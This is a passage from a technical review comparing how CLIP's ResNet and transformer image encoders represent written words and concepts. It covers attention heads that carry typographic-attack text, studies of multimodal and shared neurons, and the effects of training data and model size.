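| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9%, 72.2% | 79.8%, 79.5% | 75.1% |
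| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1%, 75.3% | 83.7%, 83.4% | 80.0% |
| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7%, 68.8% | 83.2%, 82.6% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9%, 78.6% | 85.1%, 84.7% | 80.8% |

The largest gain, 22.06 points, was on ViT-g. The largest encoder gained least, though it started with the highest accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point in the four larger encoders and rose slightly in ViT-B.

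The selected heads are a small minority. Hufe and colleagues report that they make up 10.1% of the heads in ViT-L and a smaller share in the other models, but they count 12 heads per layer in ViT-L, which has 16. With 16 per layer, the 29 selected heads would be about 7.6% of the total.

In every encoder, blurring the words works better than switching off heads. The gap between the two roughly shows how much influence the words still have after the heads are switched off, because a blurred word covers part of the picture but is hard to read. In ViT-B, switching off eight heads comes within two points of blurring. In ViT-g the gap is almost 11 points, or about a third of the improvement from blurring, so much of a word's influence in that encoder apparently remains after the 29 heads are switched off.

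The heads also affected accuracy on real photographs of labelled objects. It rose by 11.9 to 16.6 points on RTA-100, and by 9.4 to 31.1 points on the photographs that Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau released with *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022).

A reading test gave similar results. The task was to match pictures of words with entries from a short list. Removing ViT-B's eight heads lowered its accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0%. Removing ViT-H's heads lowered its accuracy only from 63.5% to 51.3%, so it could still read most of the words it had read before. The heads contribute to reading, but at least the larger encoders can also read words without them.

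### Turning attention up and down

Head 5 in layer 6 has the highest text score in ViT-B. When a picture contains writing, this head shifts attention from the class token to the image patches. It also responds to writing that researchers didn't add to the pictures. Hufe and colleagues found that the ordinary ImageNet pictures to which it responded most strongly contained incidental writing, such as watermarks and copyright notices.

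They used this behaviour for a more gradual test of causation. In the selected heads, they fixed the attention on the class token at a value α and rescaled the attention on the patches:

a′_class = α

a′_i = (1 − α) a_i / Σ_j a_j

The sum over j covers all patches. The head takes nothing from the patches at α = 1 and everything from them at α = 0. Raising α made the false words less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. This is good evidence that the attacks work partly through what these heads take from the patches. A comparison with other heads, which a later study provides, would strengthen that evidence.

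### A separate dictionary for each head

In a 2026 preprint, Liu and colleagues object to choosing heads by attention weights, because a head can attend strongly to a text patch and still pass on little information about the text. They examine the heads' outputs instead, using sparse dictionaries trained on the last fifth of the layers in each of five OpenCLIP transformers.

These dictionaries resemble those of sparse autoencoders, but each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to a single head. A shared decoder predicts the attention layer's output from all the heads' features. In ViT-B/16, each head outputs 64 numbers and has a dictionary of 1,024 features, 16 times as many. Only the 128 most active features in the layer stay on at a time.

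Liu and colleagues use two scores to find the features that respond to writing. The first is the Clarity Score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. With v_i for CLIP's vector of the i-th of N such images,

CS = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} cos(v_i, v_j)

The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of images for a feature. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike, while a feature for writing scores low because its images may include a product label, a book and a watermarked landscape. In the examples from ViT-B/16, two object features scored 0.70 and 0.72, and two text features scored 0.23 and 0.27.

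But features can also score low for other reasons. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) applied a clarity measure to 17,455 sparse autoencoder features from the final class token of a ViT-L/14, and most scored unexpectedly low. Those low scores do not mean that most of the encoder's features respond to writing.

The second score, the Text Attribution Score, measures whether a feature's activation depends on the patches with text. Let a_j be the class token's attention to token j, and let g_j be how well the information from that token matches the feature. The head's total contribution to the feature is b = Σ a_j g_j. The effect of directing a little more attention to token j is

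d_j = a_j (g_j − b)

This is positive if the token matches the feature better than the head's weighted average does. The Text Attribution Score, TAS, is the average of d_j over the text patches, with negative values counted as zero. The normalized version compares it with the same average for the other patches:

nTAS = TAS_text / (TAS_text + TAS_other)

It ranges from 0 for a feature that depends only on the rest of the picture to 1 for one that depends only on the text. An invented example with one text patch and one object patch shows how the result can differ from an attention score:

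| Token | Attention a | Match g | Contribution a × g | Effect d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Text patch | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.84 |
| Object patch | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.08 |

This head puts two thirds of its patch attention on the text, so *Dyslexify* would score it 0.67. But the feature depends mainly on the object, and its nTAS is 0.

To calculate the scores, the researchers shrank each picture by 20% in height or width and wrote a word in the free strip, so that it didn't cover the object. The strip could be on any of the four sides.

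### Heads for text, heads for objects and the rest

A head's score is the average over its features. In the late layers of all five encoders, heads with a high nTAS tended to have a low Clarity Score, although the two scores use quite different measurements. Liu and colleagues conclude that heads dominated by written words are separate from heads dominated by objects. For ViT-B/16, training the dictionaries three times with different random seeds produced almost the same ranking of heads.

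The scores form a range rather than two distinct groups. The researchers select a head if its Clarity Score is more than one standard deviation below its layer's average, or if its nTAS is far enough above the average, and leave the heads in the middle unassigned. If the Clarity Scores in a layer followed a normal distribution, the Clarity Score cutoff would select about 16% of its heads, or two or three out of 16. The method finds the most text-oriented heads but doesn't establish what most of the others do. An average can also hide a mixture, since a head with equal numbers of text and object features would fall in the middle.

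Even the selected heads don't all respond to the same writing. In one ViT-B/16 example, head 7 in layer 10 responded to "cauliflower" on a neon sign but not to "pot" on a sticky note. Head 11 in layer 11 responded clearly to "pot" but only to part of "cauliflower".

### Suppressing the text heads

For the main test, Liu and colleagues set α to 1 in the selected heads. They tested on the three sets of labelled photographs and a fourth set of ImageNet pictures to which an image editor had added words as neon signs, billboards, engraved plates and other kinds of lettering. The table shows average accuracy for the five encoders and includes results from the researchers' own run of *Dyslexify*.

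| Heads selected by | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| nTAS | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Clarity Score, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

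The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues. The abstract gives a loss of up to 1% on ordinary images. This matches the average loss when heads are selected by Clarity Score, but ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points with that selection. The adaptive version reduced this loss to 0.4 points. It suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text.

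Unlike *Dyslexify*, the study also compared the selected heads with other heads. For each encoder, the researchers suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set chosen by Clarity Score. On average, suppressing the random sets improved accuracy on pictures with false words in two encoders and reduced it in three. The Clarity Score set beat even the best random set in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. Suppressing the random sets also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the encoder.

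These results only partly support the criticism of attention weights. *Dyslexify* uses the weights to decide which heads to test first, but it selects a head only if switching it off helps. On the edited images, *Dyslexify* did about as well as the new method for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, but worse for the three larger encoders. This fits Liu and colleagues' claim that attention weights become a noisier guide as networks get deeper.

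The dictionaries aren't essential for ranking heads, either. Liu and colleagues compared several rankings with the effect of suppressing each head alone. In ViT-B/16, the rank correlation was 0.57 for nTAS, 0.71 for the Clarity Score, and 0.65 for a simpler gradient method that uses no dictionary. The dictionaries are more useful for identifying what a head responds to and for ranking heads without adding text to the pictures.

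Liu and colleagues chose their heads from the last fifth of the network, but the top-scoring head in Hufe and colleagues' ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6, is earlier than that. Both selections work, so there seems to be more than one place to block a written word's effect on the output.

### Do the heads respond to letters or to meaning?

The selected heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing. Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes and got almost the same nTAS ranking of heads in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, rankings based on blank or solid strips also predicted the heads' effects fairly well, so some of its "text heads" may respond to borders in general.

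The heads may still distinguish between words. In a test with 100 different words, for 69% of the text-responsive features in layer 11 of ViT-B/16, at least five of the ten images that activated the feature most strongly contained the same word. Such a feature could still depend on spelling alone. A feature for "sofa" that also responded to the written word "couch" would be better evidence that features respond to meaning.

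Materzyńska and colleagues studied this question at the output of a ViT-B/32. They gave the image encoder photographs and pictures of written category names, and matched the two without using the text encoder. The closest written name was correct for 15.6% of photographs from Places365, a collection with 365 kinds of scenes, and for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs. Guessing would give about 0.3% and 0.1%. A written word and a photograph of its subject therefore get somewhat similar vectors, which the zero-shot attacks had not established. The similarity is fairly weak, since ordinary zero-shot classification with a simple caption was correct for 37.3% and 56.7% of the photographs.

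The encoder can also read meaningless strings. When Materzyńska and colleagues matched pictures of 20,000 random letter strings to the text encoder's representations of the same strings, the top match was correct 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words.

The researchers then trained linear projections to separate the two abilities. One projection, which kept only 64 dimensions of the 512-number image vector, raised the score for random strings to 88.2% but reduced object classification on ImageNet from 56.7% to 0.2%. Another, meant to remove spelling, reduced matching of real words from 76.3% to 1.4%, while object classification fell only to 50.4%. Spelling and appearance are thus largely separable at the output, even though written words and the things they name have somewhat similar vectors.

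### Can separate heads carry a joint representation?

Goh and colleagues attributed reading to ResNet channels that respond both to a written word and to images of what it names. Hufe and colleagues and Liu and colleagues identified attention heads that carry text information through the encoder. These claims could both be true of the same encoder, because the first is about what it represents and the second is about how information moves through it.

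Suppose a transformer has an MLP neuron that is active both at patches that show a pizza and at patches that contain the word "pizza". In a later layer, one head attends to writing and another to objects, and each carries the neuron's output to the class token. If we switch off the first head, the classifier no longer mistakes a dog labelled "pizza" for a pizza, but it still recognizes a photograph of a pizza. The experiment would show a clean separation between the heads even though the neuron is multimodal. Two separate neurons for the food and the word would give the same result, as they would with typographic attacks.

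Liu and colleagues' dictionaries can't distinguish these cases because they describe the outputs of attention heads rather than MLP neurons, and each feature can draw on only one head. If one head represents the word and another represents the food, no feature can combine them, even if MLP neurons do.

MLP neurons might join a word and an object in the class token, once attention heads have brought both kinds of information there, or in the patches, as in the pizza example. The patches look more promising, since the late heads take most of their useful information from them rather than from the class token.

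The neurons in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32 would be good candidates because they have the largest second-order effects. But the texts that Gandelsman and colleagues assigned to these neurons describe how they affect the output, not whether they respond to photographs or written words. For example, the top texts for neuron 4 in layer 9 include "snowy", "frost" and "Picture with falling snowflakes". These texts would fit a neuron that responds only to photographs of snow, or one that also responds to the written word "snow". Comparing the neuron's activations on photographs of snow and images of the word would distinguish the two cases.

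If many late neurons responded to photographs, drawings and written words alike, the transformers would have counterparts of the ResNets' multimodal neurons, and the text heads would be part of the path from those neurons to the output. If none did, a written word and the object it names might share a direction spread over many neurons, or they might be combined only when the heads add their contributions to the class token.

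The ResNets' attention pooling layer also has heads, but there seems to be no published search for ones that read text. The closest work is by Bu and Gandelsman, who described the pooling heads of RN50x16 with lists of words but didn't test them on writing. Some of the lists are hard to interpret. One head got "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery", and another got "salford", "jcpenney" and "chattanooga". The second list could come from shop signs and place names, but the words alone aren't enough to confirm that.

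One could adapt the *Dyslexify* score by measuring how much weight each pooling head gives to the grid positions that contain text. This score would be less precise than in a transformer's early layers, because each position in the last layer of a ResNet reflects a large area of the picture. A better test would compare what a known multimodal neuron contributes through each head for photographs and for written words.

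If information from written words and photographs mostly passed through different heads in the ResNet, the network would have both neurons that respond to words and photographs and separate routes for each. The apparent difference between the backbones would then arise partly because researchers studied channels in the ResNet and heads in the transformer. If the information passed through the same heads, switching one off would weaken the responses to both an object and its written name, and a defence like *Dyslexify* would probably cause a larger drop in a ResNet's accuracy on ordinary images.

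## Is it the backbone or the training that makes the difference?

The existing comparisons suggest that training matters more than the backbone, although none of them tests neurons in both of CLIP's backbones for multimodality. People find single units in a CLIP ResNet and a CLIP transformer about equally predictable, and training on captioned images seems to change both backbones in a similar way. Part of the apparent difference between the backbones may also come from how thoroughly researchers have examined each one.

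### Which comparisons are matched?

At least five things could explain why researchers have described multimodal neurons in CLIP's ResNets but not in its transformers:

- the backbone
- the use of captions in training
- the choice of training images
- the size of the network
- the effort spent looking

To isolate the effect of either the backbone or the training, we would need to compare two networks that differ only in that factor. The pairs that researchers have compared usually differ in other ways too.

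| Pair of networks | Backbone | Training images | Trained with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RN50 and ViT-B/32 | Different | Same | Both |
| OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Same | Different | Both |
| OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and a ViT-B/16 classifier | Same | Different | One |
| OpenAI's RN50 and an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Different | Different | Both |
| OpenAI's RN50x4 and Inception v1 | Different | Different | One |

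The first pair is best for comparing backbones, although its two encoders also differ in size and in how finely they divide an image.

Goh and colleagues based the original claim that CLIP's neurons are unusual on a comparison between neurons in CLIP's ResNet and the face detector in Inception v1. Both networks are convolutional, but they differ in design, training images and the use of captions, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

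### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine networks on human participants, including a CLIP ResNet-50 and a CLIP ViT-B. Each trial concerned one unit:

1. One side of the screen showed nine ImageNet images that strongly activate the unit, and the other side showed nine with very low activations.
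2. The middle showed two more images, one from each extreme.
3. The participant chose which of the two belonged with the strongly activating images.

A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people saw each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

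All nine networks scored about 80%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The transformers and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, did somewhat worse than Inception v1, which was almost a decade old. These results show no sign of a large gap between CLIP's two backbones.

A small gap could still exist. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. In their pilot, unit scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 84 units per network, the standard error of a difference between two networks is √(2 × 15² / 84), or about 2.3 points, so the study could easily miss a gap of four points.

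The nine networks include a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B both with and without CLIP training, so backbone and training can be compared separately. A layer's score correlated strongly with its depth in both CLIP networks, but much more weakly in the same two designs trained on ImageNet alone. This pattern therefore depends on the training rather than the backbone. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a large dataset makes later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder. However, CLIP's training differs from ImageNet training in its captions and choice of images as well as the amount of data, so any of these could be responsible.

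The depth effect also matters for the 2021 study, which examined only the last layer of each ResNet. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of neurons interpretable, but the share may be lower in the rest of the network if later layers in CLIP are easier to interpret.

The comparison between the two CLIP networks also has weaknesses. The researchers sampled from convolution layers, normalization layers and the outputs of whole blocks in the convolutional networks, but only from MLP layers in the transformers, so they compared different kinds of unit. It is also unclear whether the two networks had the same training data. The researchers describe both as trained on 400 million images from LAION, a public collection, but for the ResNet they also cite the paper that introduced OpenAI's own models.

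Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with feature visualizations in place of the real example images. The visualizations helped people less than real images did in every network tested, but the transformers were not tested. The researchers chose not to use the method that Ghiasi and colleagues had developed for transformers, because one of its steps adds large-scale noise to the image. They considered this a random search for images that activate the unit, and without the noise the pictures became unintelligible. If they are right, the skulls and disco balls in Ghiasi and colleagues' visualizations may depend more on chance than they appear to.

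The 80% scores also overstate how well the units are understood. For the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50, the researchers replaced the two most extreme test images with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with real example images and fell close to chance with feature visualizations. They didn't run this harder test on a transformer, so we can't use it to compare the two backbones.

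### Predictable units and multimodal units

These scores measure how well people can predict a unit's response, not whether the unit is multimodal. A unit that responds to anything red would be easy to predict, but it would not be recognizing the same concept in photographs, drawings and writing. The test images all came from ImageNet, so they included few drawings or written names.

A multimodal neuron might even get a low score. Suppose the example images for a Spider-Man neuron show people in costume, and one of the two test images shows the word "spider" on a page. A participant looking for red and blue suits would have to guess. The neuron responds consistently to one subject, but its responses are hard to predict from how the images look.

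Automated measures could have the same problem. Human answers are expensive to collect, so Zimmermann and colleagues released theirs as a dataset for developing cheaper tests. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes several automated measures and user studies that compare them with human judgement. The measures include polysemanticity and clarity (how easily a person can see the common theme in a unit's images).

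These measures use vectors that represent the meaning of each image. If the vectors for a photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" are far apart, a neuron that responds to both may look unclear or polysemantic. Materzyńska and colleagues found that such pairs were only weakly similar in the output of a CLIP transformer, so a measure based on that output may be unreliable for comparing multimodality across backbones.

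### What do captions add?

Training on captions seems to affect what a network represents, at least at the level of whole layers. In *DeVil*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to turn a vision network's activations into a prompt for a language model, which then described the image. They left the vision network and the language model unchanged. If the descriptions are good, the activations must contain much of the information needed to write a caption.

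The descriptions were scored against captions from the web. CIDEr and BLEU-4 measure overlap in phrasing, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned.

| Vision network | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 65.7 | 5.9 | 15.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 6.8 | 17.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 86.3 | 7.5 | 18.4 |

Switching from ImageNet training to CLIP training raises the CIDEr score by 12.7 points, and switching from CLIP's ResNet to its transformer raises it by another 7.9. Both matter here, though training appears to matter somewhat more. The table has no transformer trained on ImageNet, so we can't tell whether CLIP training would help a transformer as much as it helps the ResNet.

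The transformer had an advantage even though both CLIP encoders learned from the same data. This makes it less likely that CLIP's transformers lack multimodal neurons because they represent less of what captions describe. But Dani and colleagues decoded entire layers, so their scores don't show what any single neuron represents.

In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) compared brain recordings with networks that include all the combinations missing from this table. They used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each in three versions: one trained on images alone, one on ImageNet labels and one with CLIP. They fitted linear models that used each network's activations to predict activity in brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. The brain data came from scans of eight people who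 had looked at the same 906 photographs.

All six versions made statistically significant predictions for at least 90% of the small volumes of tissue measured. A network therefore doesn't need to be trained on captions, or to have a particular backbone, to predict activity in these areas. Bavaresco and colleagues cite an earlier study in which convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well, and the training images mattered more than the training objective.

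These results provide little evidence about neurons. The study mainly tested language models that received only written descriptions of the photographs, and the best of these predicted brain activity almost as well as the vision networks did. A model that never processes an image can't have a neuron that responds to photographs of a face, so two systems can evidently make similar predictions with very different internal units.

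In their 2021 study, Goh and colleagues also saw similar features in a variant of the model that learned to predict captions word by word instead of picking the right caption from a batch. This suggests that the contrastive objective isn't necessary for such features, and that the captions or the images that come with them are more likely to be responsible. The observation doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, and it doesn't address the choice of backbone.

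### Written words in the training images

Pictures on the web often contain writing, and their captions may repeat it. For example, a photograph of a book might have the caption "The Great Gatsby, first edition". An encoder that can read the cover could pick this caption from a batch of 32,768 with very little other information about how the book looks. CLIP's training would therefore reward reading, as Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*.

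The explanation applies equally to both backbones because both get the same reward for matching the caption. It also fits the results for typographic attacks, where accuracy varied far more between versions of a single transformer design trained on different data than between OpenAI's two backbones.

But a model could learn to read without learning to connect a word with its subject. In the book example, neurons or attention heads that respond only to writing would be enough.

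Even if captions containing "spider" accompany photographs, drawings and pictures of the written word, CLIP could use separate neurons to match each kind of image with its captions. A single neuron for all three might be more efficient, but CLIP could match the images with their captions without one.

One could test the role of writing in the training images by training the same encoder twice, once on the original images and once on copies with all the writing blurred. A neuron for spiders might well appear in both versions, but it should respond to the written word only in the first. Doing this with both backbones would show whether a ResNet and a transformer learn to connect the word with the animal in the same way.

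### Neurons that different networks share

Some neurons have counterparts in networks with different backbones and different training. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a method for finding them without deciding in advance what they should respond to. It runs the same images through two networks and computes how closely each neuron in one follows each neuron in the other:

sim(u, v) = average of ((u_t − μ_u) / σ_u) × ((v_t − μ_v) / σ_v)

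u_t and v_t are the activations of the two neurons at the same position of the same image, and μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The average covers all positions in all images. The result is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall together in proportion. The method keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's closest matches, which removes pairs where one neuron's best match is much closer to other neurons.

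The study covered eight networks. Three generate images, and each of the other five had to have a matching neuron in the same generator:

| Network | Backbone | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet | ImageNet labels |
| DINO-ResNet50 | ResNet | Images alone |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | ResNet | Images and captions |
| DINO-ViT | Transformer | Images alone |
| MAE | Transformer | Images alone |

Using 1,600 generated images, the researchers typically found around 50 concepts that the networks shared, including object parts, contours and colours. So neurons for simple visual concepts can appear in both backbones, whether or not the network was trained on captions.

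CLIP's transformer wasn't included, and the generators had learned from ImageNet or from pictures of cats or horses. Their images would contain little for a Spider-Man neuron to respond to, and only slightly more for an emotion neuron. Correlation can also mislead. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, two matched "tongue" neurons were active where the tongue would normally be, perhaps because they respond to the surrounding parts of the face.

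In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the MLP neurons of OpenCLIP transformers, using 50,000 generated images of ImageNet's categories. They found shared neurons in transformers trained with captions and in transformers trained on images alone. They included no ResNets, so neither study matches a CLIP ResNet with a CLIP transformer.

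One could compare the two backbones by looking for the closest match to RN50x4's Spider-Man neuron among the 36,864 neurons of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, using photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. Both encoders learned from the same data, so a close match would be good evidence that the transformer has a counterpart. If no neuron matched well, the most obvious candidates would be ruled out, but the concept might still be spread across several neurons.

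### Does a larger network have cleaner neurons?

Larger networks have more room for neurons that each represent a single concept, so differences in size could be mistaken for differences between backbones. Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from size, but their networks ranged only from about 7 million to 89 million parameters and also differed in design. Dravid and colleagues studied vision transformers with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters.

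The number of shared neurons grew with size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues describe this with the formula

R = c N^α

where R is the number of shared neurons, N is the average number of neurons in the matched networks, and c is a constant. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total would fall by 60%. Untrained networks produced hardly any matches and no such trend.

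The researchers also measured how many neurons in the OpenCLIP transformers respond to a single visual feature. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether the responses reflected one coherent feature. At each transformer size, they tested five groups of 100 shared neurons and five matched groups of other neurons. As the transformers got larger, the proportion of neurons judged to respond to one feature rose among the shared neurons and fell among the others.

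Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a simple model. A network has a limited budget for giving features their own neurons, and this budget grows with N. Some features matter more than others, and the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature gets an isolation score s, which compares how much of its best neuron's activity comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else. The network then maximizes

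Σ w_r log(1 + s_r)

where w_r is the importance of feature r, and the scores must add up to no more than the budget. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature helps more than cleaning up one that is already clear. The best solution is

s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The table gives an example with β = 2, where the larger network has about four and a half times as many neurons and the cutoff rises from 10 to 20.

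| Rank of the feature | Isolation in the small network | Isolation in the large network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

If a feature needs a score of at least 3 to have a recognizable neuron, the small network has five such neurons and the large one has ten. The original five are also cleaner in the large network, while features that miss the cutoff remain mixed.

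The model may explain why some people have their own neuron and most don't. A politician who appears constantly in the training data would rank high, and an obscure actor would share neurons with other subjects. But Dravid and colleagues didn't apply the model to named people or measure how important each feature is to the network. Other models could produce a similar curve.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the flat scores in the human experiment. That experiment sampled units at random, so it would mostly pick units outside the small shared group. If a few neurons improved and many others declined, the average could stay the same or even fall.

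The 2026 study also varied more than model size. It paired the larger OpenCLIP transformers with different image generators, so the definition of a shared neuron changed slightly from one size to the next. GPT-5.4 judged visual coherence rather than multimodality, so it could have rejected a neuron because its images mixed photographs with writing.

### The effort spent looking

Researchers have searched for multimodal neurons much more thoroughly in CLIP's ResNets than in its transformers. The closest equivalent for the transformers is Ghiasi and colleagues' description of five neurons.

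The transformers also have more places to look. Suppose that 50 of the 36,864 neurons in ViT-B/32 were multimodal and someone examined 500 neurons at random. The chance of missing all 50 would be

(1 − 50 / 36,864)^500 ≈ 0.51

so the search would fail about half the time. In the last layer of RN50x4, with 2,560 neurons, the same search would almost certainly find some of them. An unsuccessful search of this size would therefore mean much less in a transformer.

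Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception v1 with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing ViT-B/32 would cost around $130,000, and at 30 responses per neuron it would take 1.1 million responses.

Automating the search would take far less work, because one run of the encoder gives the activations of all its neurons for an image. A program could rank the neurons by how consistently they respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing, and people would only have to check the highest-ranked ones. Researchers could test the program on OpenAI's ResNets by checking whether it finds the multimodal neurons already known there.
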